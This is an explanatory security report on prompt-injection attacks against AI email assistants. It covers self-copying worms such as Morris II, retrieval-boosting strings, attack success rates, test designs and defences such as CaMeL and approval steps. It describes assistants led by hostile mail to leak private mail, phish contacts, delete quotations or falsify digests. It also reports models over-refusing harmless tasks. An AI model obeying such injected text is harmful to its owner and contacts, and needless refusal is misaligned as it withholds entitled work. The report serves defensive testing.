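- **The assistant copies the instructions into mail to somebody new.** A reply to the sender doesn't spread anything if the sender already has the text.
- **The recipient's assistant reads the copy and obeys it.** A recipient without an assistant is a dead end, as is one whose assistant ignores the instructions.

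An approval step interferes with the second condition, because each owner along the chain would have to overlook the copied text.

### Morris II

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the first worm designed to spread this way and described it in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They named it Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988, and tested it on email assistants they had set up themselves using Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

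In one version, the assistant kept incoming mail in a store and searched it when writing replies. When a search retrieved the hostile email, the assistant wrote a reply containing private data and a copy of the email's instructions, and the reply went into the next person's store. In the other version, which Nassi describes in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024), instructions hidden in an image made the assistant forward the message, which could contain spam or propaganda.

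The test used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. That result describes a network of such assistants, whereas many recipients of ordinary business mail wouldn't have one.

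The attack has worked on more than one generation of models. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced it with Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, after the original experiments.

### Would the assistant ever find the message?

Chang and colleagues argue that the hardest step is getting the model to read the hostile text, and that earlier experiments mostly skipped it by guaranteeing the model would see the text. Chang's team tested that step separately.

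Many assistants search by meaning. They convert the question and every stored message into vectors (lists of numbers), with similar vectors for texts on similar subjects. They then score each message by the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's, sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and pass the highest-scoring messages to the model. In these tests the model received five messages, so a hostile email had to score in the top five to reach it.

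An ordinary injection did not achieve this in any of 11 standard document collections. Morris II opened the hostile email with a harmless company description to improve its chances of being retrieved, but Chang and colleagues found that this method's retrieval rate was effectively zero in their setting. The spread rates Morris II reports may therefore be far higher than they would be in a real mailbox.

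They then added a short string of words that software had chosen to raise the email's score for a particular question. Finding a string cost as little as $0.21 per question. The table shows how often the agent retrieved the email and how often it copied the instructions into mail it sent.

| Hostile email | GPT-4o: retrieved | GPT-4o: copied | GPT-4o-mini: retrieved | GPT-4o-mini: copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
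| Given directly to the model | Not tested | 1% | Not tested | 83% |
| With the owner's question added | 56% | 8% | 63% | 46% |
| With the chosen words added | 100% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| With both added | 100% | 18% | 100% | 64% |

Adding the question alone often failed because the agent reworded it before searching. GPT-4o read the email containing the chosen words every time, but never copied its instructions. Chang and colleagues attribute this to openly suspicious text, such as the word "worm". A less obvious message might have worked better. However, GPT-4o sent the phishing link from the same email in 84% of runs when the email included both additions.

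The attacker has to guess what the owner will ask and which search model the assistant uses. Words chosen for one small model worked 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, but words chosen for OpenAI's worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that combine this search with keyword matching or re-rank the results, and they say either might help.

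They also counted a copy as successful once it appeared in an outgoing email, without testing whether a second assistant would find it. The second assistant might be less likely to find it, because the attacker chose the words to match the first owner's question and the next owner will probably ask about something else. This mismatch does not protect an assistant that reads every message as it arrives.

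### A quieter copy

OpenAI's GPT-Red found a less noticeable version in June 2026, and OpenAI published it on 25 September. In the example retold in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a user asked an assistant to answer a personal trainer's email and book a session. The email contained instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly for a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so its reply contained the injection.

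Quoting an earlier message is normal in email, which makes this copy harder to recognise than one in Chang and colleagues' test. Cross (2026) points out in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI showed one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents. The copy also went back to the address it came from. To spread, it would have to reach somebody else, for instance through a forward or a group reply. The vulnerable model was an internal research version based on GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI has since added self-copying to the attacks it trains its models to resist.

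### When the spread dies out

A simple calculation shows what a worm needs. Let m be the number of messages carrying the copy that each infected mailbox sends, v the share of them that a vulnerable assistant reads, and s the share of those readings in which the assistant obeys and starts sending copies itself. Each infected mailbox then infects, on average,

R = m × v × s

new ones. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. Above 1, it grows. All the inputs below are invented.

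| Situation | m | v | s | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people have a vulnerable assistant | 40 | 10% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Twice as many do | 40 | 20% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Twice as many do, but owners stop three-quarters of the copies | 10 | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Few do, but the assistant writes to 400 contacts | 400 | 10% | 20% | 8 |

If the attacker starts with 100 infected mailboxes and R is 0.8, the next rounds add 80, then 64, and the total levels off at about 500. If R is 1.6, the tenth round alone adds about 11,000. If each infected mailbox sends 40 messages and the attack succeeds on 20% of those that vulnerable assistants read, R reaches 1 when vulnerable assistants read 12.5% of the messages. A worm that fails today could therefore spread later, unchanged, because more people have connected assistants to their mail.

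The formula overstates growth after the first few rounds, because colleagues write mostly to one another and a copy sent to an already infected mailbox doesn't infect a new one. Mail providers may also start blocking the text once they have seen enough copies. But the average doesn't show that some people, like Brandt's contacts in sales, may write to hundreds of companies.

### Outside research

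There appears to be no public report of a self-copying injection spreading through real mailboxes. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one observed on public email systems. In 2024, the researchers who built Morris II predicted that AI worms would appear in real products within a few years, according to MediaPost. In August 2026, Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* still described one as a future event.

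Researchers have come closer with commercial products. Radware's ZombieAgent included a method in which ChatGPT leaked addresses from the inbox and the attacker's server mailed the injection to them. The assistant didn't need permission to send mail, but the messages came from a stranger, without the advantage of the owner's name. Defenders could also stop the spread by blocking that server.

Håkon Måløy showed that Microsoft's Copilot for Word could copy instructions from a source document into the new document it wrote. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that two attempts at a fix failed and that Måløy published after 144 days without a fix in place. People would have to share and reuse the documents for the instructions to spread, so they would probably spread more slowly than by email.

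The lack of reports is better evidence against a widespread worm than against a deleted quotation or a stolen price. Such a worm would leave copies in thousands of sent folders and inboxes, where somebody would probably find one. But a worm that died out after a dozen mailboxes could easily have escaped notice.

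## Testing an assistant against each goal

Whether any of these attacks would work on Helen Brandt's assistant depends on its model, its permissions and the settings she has chosen. Carrow Pumps can learn more by testing a copy of her setup than by reading about somebody else's. Each of the attacker's goals has a result that anyone with the right accounts can observe, such as a message arriving or a line appearing in a digest, so a tester doesn't need to see inside the model.

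### Setting up a test mailbox

To test email applications, Wu and colleagues connected each one to a mailbox containing invented bills and contacts, sent it hostile emails from a second account, waited (five minutes by default) and checked what had happened. They used only accounts they controlled, so no real mail was at risk.

Carrow could do this with three accounts, one each for the assistant, the attacker and a contact, such as a fictional colleague in accounts. The assistant should have the same permissions, approval settings and memory as Brandt's, because a test with sending switched off proves little about an assistant that can send. Each private email should contain a marker, an invented code that appears nowhere else. If the code from Aldine's quotation turns up in the attacker's inbox, the tester knows the quotation leaked, even if the assistant reworded everything around the code.

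The test attacks can be harmless. The phishing link can lead to a blank page on Carrow's own server, and the quotation that the attacker wants deleted can come from an invented supplier.

| Attacker's goal | The attack succeeded if | Partial successes to record |
|---|---|---|
| A false verdict | The assistant labels the hostile email safe | It gives no verdict, or a late one |
| Lasting trust | A new allowlist entry, filter rule or memory appears, and a later email from that sender skips a check | The entry appears but changes nothing later |
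| A competitor's mail removed or played down | The chosen quotation leaves the inbox, or the digest omits it | The assistant removes a different message, or lists the quotation last |
| A malicious link or false fact in a digest | The digest contains the marked link or amount | The digest includes it but attributes it to the sender |
| Private mail sent in a reply or forward | An email containing the marker reaches the attacker's account | The assistant finds the private email, or writes a draft containing the marker |
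| Private mail sent through a web request | The log of the tester's server shows the marker | The server gets a request without the marker, or the answer contains a link that nobody has opened |
| Harmful mail in the owner's name | The test message reaches the contact's account | A draft addressed to the contact appears |

Partial successes are worth recording because a slightly different email might have fully succeeded. A request for the owner's approval counts as a partial success because the model has already followed the attacker's instructions, and the attack now depends on whether a busy owner clicks "Allow".

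### Clean copies, resets and repeats

For every hostile email, the tester should prepare a clean copy without the injection, as Forcepoint did, to rule out ordinary summarising errors.

The clean runs also show whether the assistant still does its job. A defence can stop attacks by making the assistant useless, so the tester should record whether each run finished the owner's task. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes tests of PromptGuard, a detector that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than a competing defence, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19% of the users' tasks. So the test mailbox should also contain harmless mail that resembles an attack, such as a colleague asking for a file or a supplier changing its delivery address.

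The tester should run each case twice, once as an attended request and once as a background run. For every model in the memory benchmark described earlier, attacks succeeded more often in background runs. Between cases, the tester has to restore deleted mail and clear the memory and any new rules, because a leftover entry could influence the next result. A test of lasting trust is the exception, because it needs a second session that starts with whatever the first one stored.

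Before counting a failed attack as a success for the assistant, the tester should check that the assistant read the hostile email. If the spam filter caught it, the filter worked but the assistant wasn't tested, and another hostile email may get through. When Wu and colleagues tried four popular spam and phishing classifiers on their hostile emails, the classifiers flagged only 5% to 9% of them.

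One run per case isn't enough, since the same model can respond differently to the same email. If an attack works 14% of the time, 20 independent attempts will all fail in about one test out of 20. After 60 failures in a row, the tester can rule out success rates above about 5% with about 95% confidence. The result applies only to the attack tested, and a different one may succeed much more often.

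### 480 trials of one attack

The 2026 revision of Wu and colleagues' paper shows how large that difference can be. Their attack, designed for email assistants, relies on false claims about the mailbox's condition. A language model wrote five hostile emails for each combination of four goals and six models, and the researchers tried every email on assistants built with each of four software frameworks, for a total of 480 trials.

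Four of the other attacks tested in the same setup were plain instructions in the email, using wording published by earlier researchers. The strongest alternatives were PAIR and TAP, automated methods that revise an email repeatedly using feedback from a language model, then send the finished version once.

| Goal | Wu and colleagues' attack | Four plain-instruction attacks | Strongest alternative |
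|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of private mail | 76.67% | 3.33–9.17% | 22.50% |
| Phishing the owner's contacts | 67.50% | 4.17–8.33% | 34.17% |
| Deceptive output | 79.17% | 9.17–13.33% | 49.17% |
| Mailbox damage | 70.83% | 1.67–4.17% | 29.17% |
| All four | 73.54% | 4.58–8.13% | 33.13% |

Every column used the same models and frameworks, so the change of attack alone raised the overall rate from under 5% to over 73%. Someone who tested these assistants only with plain instructions would have thought them fairly safe.

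The choice of model made a smaller difference. The email-specific attack succeeded 57.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the six, and 85.0% against DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in between, at 72.5% and 65.0%.

The order of the four goals is less certain than the table suggests. With 120 trials for each goal, the paper's 95% confidence intervals are 58.7% to 75.2% for phishing and 71.1% to 85.5% for deceptive output, which overlap. The intervals should probably be wider, because each email appears in four trials and a well-written one may have succeeded in all of them.

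The 127 failures are also useful to someone designing a test. In 48 of them the model ignored or rejected the attacker's claims or the action based on them, and in 16 it explicitly refused. In 12 more, the assistant asked for confirmation or further authorisation. The other 51 are less reassuring:

- In 25, the assistant carried out only part of the sequence, called the wrong tool or filled in the wrong details.
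- In 14, what the assistant did failed to match the researchers' definition of success.
- In 12, the assistant lacked a tool or permission, or the software crashed.

An assistant that searches for the owner's bills and then gets the attacker's address wrong hasn't resisted the attack. A stricter definition of a successful attack also lowers the count. For deceptive output, Wu and colleagues required the assistant's answer to match a target text exactly, so a digest that paraphrased the lie would have counted as a failed attack, although it might have fooled the owner just as well. Carrow's tester can avoid this by searching for the false amount instead of the whole sentence.

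### All 63 applications

Wu and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could steal mail through real applications. They found 104 applications on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. They kept the 63 that connected a language model to a working mail service and completed the task in a test mailbox. They ran all 63 with each of the six models on Gmail, then ran the compatible ones with GPT-5.2 on ten mail services. The attack eventually succeeded in all 870 combinations of application, model and mail service.

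In the Gmail tests, the first success took 1.84 attempts on average, ranging from 1.41 with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the average would be 1/p attempts, so 1.84 attempts corresponds to a success rate of about 54%. That is lower than the 76.67% for theft in the controlled trials, but still high.

When testers repeat an attack until it succeeds, an assistant that fails on the tenth attempt gets the same score as one that fails on the first, so the number of attempts is more informative than the 100% success rate. That rate also includes the six applications that require the owner to confirm sensitive actions, where a real owner might have stopped the theft. The researchers found the applications on developers' sites and could swap their models, so the result may not apply to the assistants that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft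 and OpenAI run themselves.

Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged them. The flaws had 16 official vulnerability numbers but no patches when the paper came out, so the researchers withheld the numbers and the details that would identify the products.

### What the newest system cards report

The makers' own figures look very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of injections in outside material, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training, so Astra may have had practice with similar ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figure for the smaller GPT-6 Sol. Attacks therefore succeeded against GPT-6 Sol about 14 times as often as against Astra, so it is worth asking a vendor exactly which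 model an assistant uses.

Several makers also report results on attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. In December 2026 the company opened its own public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its researchers write and run the tests, and they keep the test items private so that they don't end up in a model's training data.

| Test and source of the figure | Model | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
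|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Astra | One | 0.21% |
| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 Sol | One | 2.87% |
| 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 0.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not given | 0% |
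| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gemini 4 Carbon | 15 | 2.5% |

The benchmark figures for Gemini come from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). The tracker's figures come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which also reports that Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

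These leading models differ much less from each other than from the weakest ones. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, an attack succeeded within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A small company that builds its own assistant on a free model could therefore face a far higher risk than the system cards of the best-known models suggest.

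### Why the figures can't share a scale

The 73.54% and 0.21% figures come from tests that differ in almost everything that affects the result, so they don't show that Astra is 350 times as safe as the models Wu and colleagues tested. Nobody has published a trial of their attack on Astra.

The largest difference is probably the effort behind the attacks. Wu and colleagues designed theirs around how email assistants work, while a general benchmark also covers coding agents and agents that operate a computer screen. A model with a low attack success rate on a benchmark can have a higher one against attacks written for a particular job. Carbon resisted every attack in the benchmark Google reported, but some attacks succeeded against it in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks. PromptArmor describes its test as the only one known to include successful attacks on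 Carbon, although Gray Swan's tracker also records some.

An attack's success can depend as much on the kind of task as on the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

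Some tests cover a model alone, and others include its safeguards. OpenAI's Gray Swan figure is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes several layers that protect Gemini when it reads mail, including classifiers that scan each email first, fixed rules about which links it may open and a separate agent that checks proposed actions. An attack that fools the model may still fail against a product with such layers, but it can succeed against another company's assistant that uses the same model without them.

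A model's instructions can change its score. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, not injections. Without a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol contacted outsiders without authorisation in 12.9% of cases. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rate was 8.4%. The policy made little difference for Astra, with rates of 1.7% and 1.4%.

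Readers can't always find these details in the maker's documents. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi calls the model's resistance to injection world class, but complains about many of the scores in Google's 217-page safety report: "I had no way to tell what they meant". For Carrow, a vendor's figure is most useful when the vendor also gives the number of tries, the safeguards in place and who wrote the attacks. Without these details, the figure is mainly useful for comparing models within the same test.

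### From one attempt to many

The number of tries deserves a calculation of its own. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The success rate in the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest was about 0.8%. With p = 0.008, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.992^100, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one success is about 55%. The table shows the formula's results for this rate and three others.

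| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, internal test) | 2% | 19% |
| 0.8% (LLMail-Inject, first phase) | 8% | 55% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, internal test) | 25% | 95% |
| 17.8% (Opus 4.6, graphical screen) | 86% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts aren't independent, however, so the formula can be far off. At Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8% per attempt, an attacker should be practically certain to succeed within 200 attempts. The measured success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so most of the 200 attempts added very little.

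One cause is that an average mixes easy and hard targets. Suppose that half of all assistants are immune to an attack and the other half give way 1.6% of the time. The average is still 0.8%. But after 100 attempts the attacker has beaten about 80% of the vulnerable half, so the overall chance of success is 40%, compared with 55% if every assistant gave way 0.8% of the time.

Automated attack tools also tend to settle on one trick and reword it, according to research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported by Help Net Security. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282, but a model retrained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. At its worst, it fell for attacks in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The test was small, though the same pattern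 appeared in three of the team's four setups. If an assistant already recognises a trick, testing it against a thousand rewordings shows little more than testing it once.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because the tenth email may be much more effective than the first. The formula is a rough guide and can be wrong in either direction. Measuring the success rate after 10, 100 and 200 tries gives better evidence than scaling up a single-attempt rate. In its own tests, Carrow should count both the emails it sent and the different techniques it tried.

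### Errors that make an assistant look safe

A test that uses only old attacks copied from the internet mostly measures whether the model saw those injections in training. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. The researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH built a defence that published attacks got past less than 0.5% of the time. But when attackers rewrote their injections over about 250 tries, they succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. A useful test therefore includes emails written for this assistant and its owner's work, and lets the tester revise them after each failed attack.

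**Counting refusals instead of outcomes can mislead a tester.** An assistant can warn its owner about an email after doing what the email asked, as Manus did when it ran the researchers' code. The tester should check the mailbox, the other accounts and the server log, whatever the assistant has written. A refusal can also stop an attack and still harm the owner. The security company Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus usually explained what was wrong with the request. Both stopped the attack, but an empty digest leaves Brandt without her morning's mail and unaware of the attack. If a competitor only wanted her to miss a quotation, the empty digest might achieve that.

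Some attack goals need no tool call, so a tester who checks only the sent folder and the trash will miss deceptive output, such as a false verdict or a planted line in a digest. In Wu and colleagues' trials, deceptive output had the highest success rate of the four goals for every attack except one, which reached 5% for all four. Plain instructions rarely got an assistant to delete anything, but they falsified its answer about one time in nine. Assistants that have read-only access or ask for approval before every action still need this part of the test.

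## Choosing controls for each goal

Carrow Pumps can put controls at several points between a hostile email's arrival and the harm it causes. Some controls change what the model reads, and others limit what the software does with the model's output. A control that works well against mail theft may do nothing about a false line in Helen Brandt's digest, so she needs to know which of the attackers' goals each control guards against.

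The most useful comparison for email comes from Wu and colleagues, who repeated their 480 attack trials under 11 different defences.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 480 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| Four generic prompt defences, such as warnings and markers around the email | 342–350 | 71.25–72.92% |
| Two language models that look for injections | 337–341 | 70.21–71.04% |
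| A detector for unverified claims about the mailbox | 334 | 69.58% |
| A prompt warning against such claims | 291 | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck, which checks the agent's reasoning and next action against the owner's goal | 180 | 37.50% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls to those the task needs | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard, which verifies claims about the mailbox and checks the action | 0 | 0% |

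Defences that only inspected the email or added warnings helped little. Checking the assistant's next action helped much more.

### Cleaning and scanning the message

Removing invisible text before the model reads an email helps against each of the attackers' goals and puts little burden on the owner, but it leaves visible instructions in place.

Labelling the email as untrusted is a weaker control because the model can ignore the label. *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), by Considus, a small developer of mail tools, compares the developer's own label to a "no junk mail" sticker on a letterbox.

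A detector only helps against attacks it recognises. The four public classifiers flagged only 5% to 9% of Wu and colleagues' hostile emails. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the classifiers look for things like password requests and suspicious links, and these emails didn't fit that pattern. The classifiers judged only the text, so a mail provider that also checks senders and links might have caught more.

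Detectors can also stop the assistant from doing its job. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own defence with 13 others, mainly on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The table shows some of the results with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fixed attacks used known wording, while the adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked and had up to 200 tries at each of 61 cases.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Average time per task |
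|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | Not tested | 11 seconds |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 34.8% | 0.9% | 52.5% | 7 seconds |
| PromptArmor, a language model that removes injections | 54.3% | 0.5% | 29.5% | 21 seconds |
| CaMeL, which plans before reading outside text | 38.0% | 0% | Not tested | 165 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 6.6% | 32 seconds |

With PIGuard, the agent completed about 40% fewer tasks, and an attacker who adapted still beat the defence more than half the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper described by Willison, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in 12 published defences, getting past most of them more than 90% of the time.

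### Choosing a model that resists

Brandt can't retrain a model, but she can choose an assistant whose maker has trained it against injections. This training alone doesn't always stop an attacker who adapts. In tests by He and colleagues on Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model trained this way, 0.8% of the fixed attacks and 24.6% of the adaptive ones succeeded.

Newer commercial models differ widely in how well they resist injection attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which covered 72 injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's then-latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were new to every model in the test, though the testers had developed them against an older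 Claude model. Both companies have released newer models since.

Training a model to resist prompt injection helps defend against every goal, but the model may then refuse legitimate work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a prompt injection benchmark. They suspect it associated the benchmark with attacks, so it may refuse less in ordinary use. Like injection detectors, this training probably helps least against a plain false statement, such as a polite notice that Aldine has changed banks.

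### Removing tools and limiting recipients

Considus offers three settings for its mail tool. The middle one lets the assistant file, label and draft mail but gives it no way to send any, so no email can trick it into sending. This protects better than telling the model to refuse, but the owner has to send the drafts herself.

Recipient limits are a compromise. Considus refuses to send to an address that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment, so an instruction to forward invoices to an unknown third party would fail. But it accepts any address in a "From" or "Cc" field, so it wouldn't stop a direct reply to Borrum. An attacker could probably also get a third address accepted by copying it on the hostile email.

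OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions the agent is authorised to take. Brandt's assistant may be allowed to send mail, but that doesn't mean it should send a price list to a competitor.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to check a set of permissions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

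- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as human approval. Meta applies the rule to an email bot. The bot can remove A by reading mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running in a test environment with no sensitive data. It can limit C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft. Brandt has to read offers from unfamiliar suppliers in her real mailbox, so limiting C is the only practical choice for her.

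The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta because C includes changes such as deleting a quotation. Willison welcomed this wider coverage but objected that Meta's diagram labelled A and C together as "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and its researcher Mick Ayzenberg explained that B covers access to any sensitive system as well as private data.

Persistent memory can undermine the rule. A session that reads only trusted mail still takes in untrusted input if it loads a note that an earlier session copied from a stranger's email. Meta also acknowledges that an agent can follow the rule and still give its user false information.

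### Making the plan before reading the mail

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, lets an assistant read hostile mail and use tools while preventing the mail from adding new actions. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text.

Suppose Brandt asks her assistant to compare this week's gasket quotations and send the comparison to Priya, a colleague in accounts. The planning model sees this request but none of the mail. It writes a short program, simplified here:

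```
mails = search_mail("gasket quotations this week")
comparison = reader("Compare these offers", mails)
send_mail(to="priya@carrow.example", body=comparison)
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It stores the emails under the name `mails` and passes them to the reading model, which returns a comparison. The software records where the comparison came from and who may read it. Before sending the message, it checks those records against Carrow's security policy. Priya may see supplier prices, so the software sends it.

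Suppose Borrum's quotation contains an instruction to send Aldine's prices to Borrum. The instruction may influence the reading model, but that model has no tool for sending mail, and the program contains no step that sends anything to Borrum. The attack would be more likely to work if the program took the recipient's address from an email. The policy check covers that case, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL blocks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a simple permission to send isn't enough, because an injection could put private data in a plausible email. CaMeL therefore also checks where the data came from.

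**A false summary can still get through.** Borrum's email could instead tell the reading model to write that Aldine is having trouble with deliveries. The software would then send that false claim to Priya as part of `comparison`. Every check would pass because the program hasn't changed, the recipient is correct and Priya is allowed to read the text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the reading model can alter only a stored value, but here that value is the comparison Brandt and Priya will rely on.

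A hostile email can also influence which of several planned actions the program takes. If Brandt tells the assistant to accept an offer below a certain price and otherwise reject it, a false price could trigger an acceptance. In systems with several agents, hostile text can also spread between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one CaMeL agent could pass such text to another as part of an instruction, and the second agent then sent private data to an outside address. They fixed this by passing instructions and data separately.

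This protection makes the assistant less flexible. CaMeL has to plan before it sees the mail, so it can't easily handle a request to read the inbox and deal with whatever is urgent. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on industrial maintenance, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

### Testing why the assistant wants to act

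AttriGuard, from March 2026, lets the model read the mail before choosing an action, then checks each tool call. It reruns the step with the same earlier actions, but rewords the outside text to make commands less forceful. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. If the second run doesn't produce a similar tool call, AttriGuard blocks the original one.

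If Brandt asks only for a summary, the assistant's attempt to forward Aldine's prices probably comes from the hostile email and should disappear in the second run. A search for this week's quotations should appear in both runs, because her request calls for it.

AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent. Its higher completion rate with Gemini was probably partly due to chance. With a Llama model, completion fell from about 60% to 54%, and adaptive attacks succeeded 9.8% of the time. The AttriGuard paper excludes attacks that only change the agent's text, so AttriGuard doesn't address a false digest. The paper also excludes requests that give an attacker full control, such as telling the assistant to complete every item on a list the attacker can edit.

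### Checking what the email claims

Wu and colleagues' attack uses false claims about the mailbox, which EmailStateGuard checks with the mail service. If an email says that the mailbox is full, the guard looks up how much storage is in use and blocks any action based on the claim if it is false. Even if the claim is true, the guard checks that the tool, the recipient and the scope of the action fit the owner's request, because a full mailbox doesn't justify sending mail to a stranger.

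None of the 480 attacks succeeded, but this doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. With no successes in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval that Wu and colleagues use is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For 480 trials this gives 3.84 / 483.84, or about 0.8%. The formula treats all the trials as independent, although each of the 120 emails appears in four of them. If the trials carried only as much information as 120 independent ones, the limit would be about 3%.

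A larger reservation is that the researchers built the guard for this particular attack. The mail service can check how full Brandt's mailbox is, but it can't check Aldine's bank account or whether Aldine's deliveries are late. The same approach could help if the software compared bank details with Carrow's own supplier records, but someone would have to connect those records and keep them accurate. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often their guard blocked legitimate actions.

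### Do approval steps work?

Of the 63 applications in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 ran without a mandatory approval step. Skipping approval is faster, but it removes the last chance for a person to stop a message before it is sent and can't be taken back.

Some evidence supports asking the owner each time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that the group who decided on each action themselves blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 54% for the group who relied on an automated reviewer and about 40% for the group who set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance.

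Standing rules did worst partly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the assistant asked.

Anthropic reports much worse results for human approval. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. The company also paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

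Owners who tire of approval requests may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect clear.

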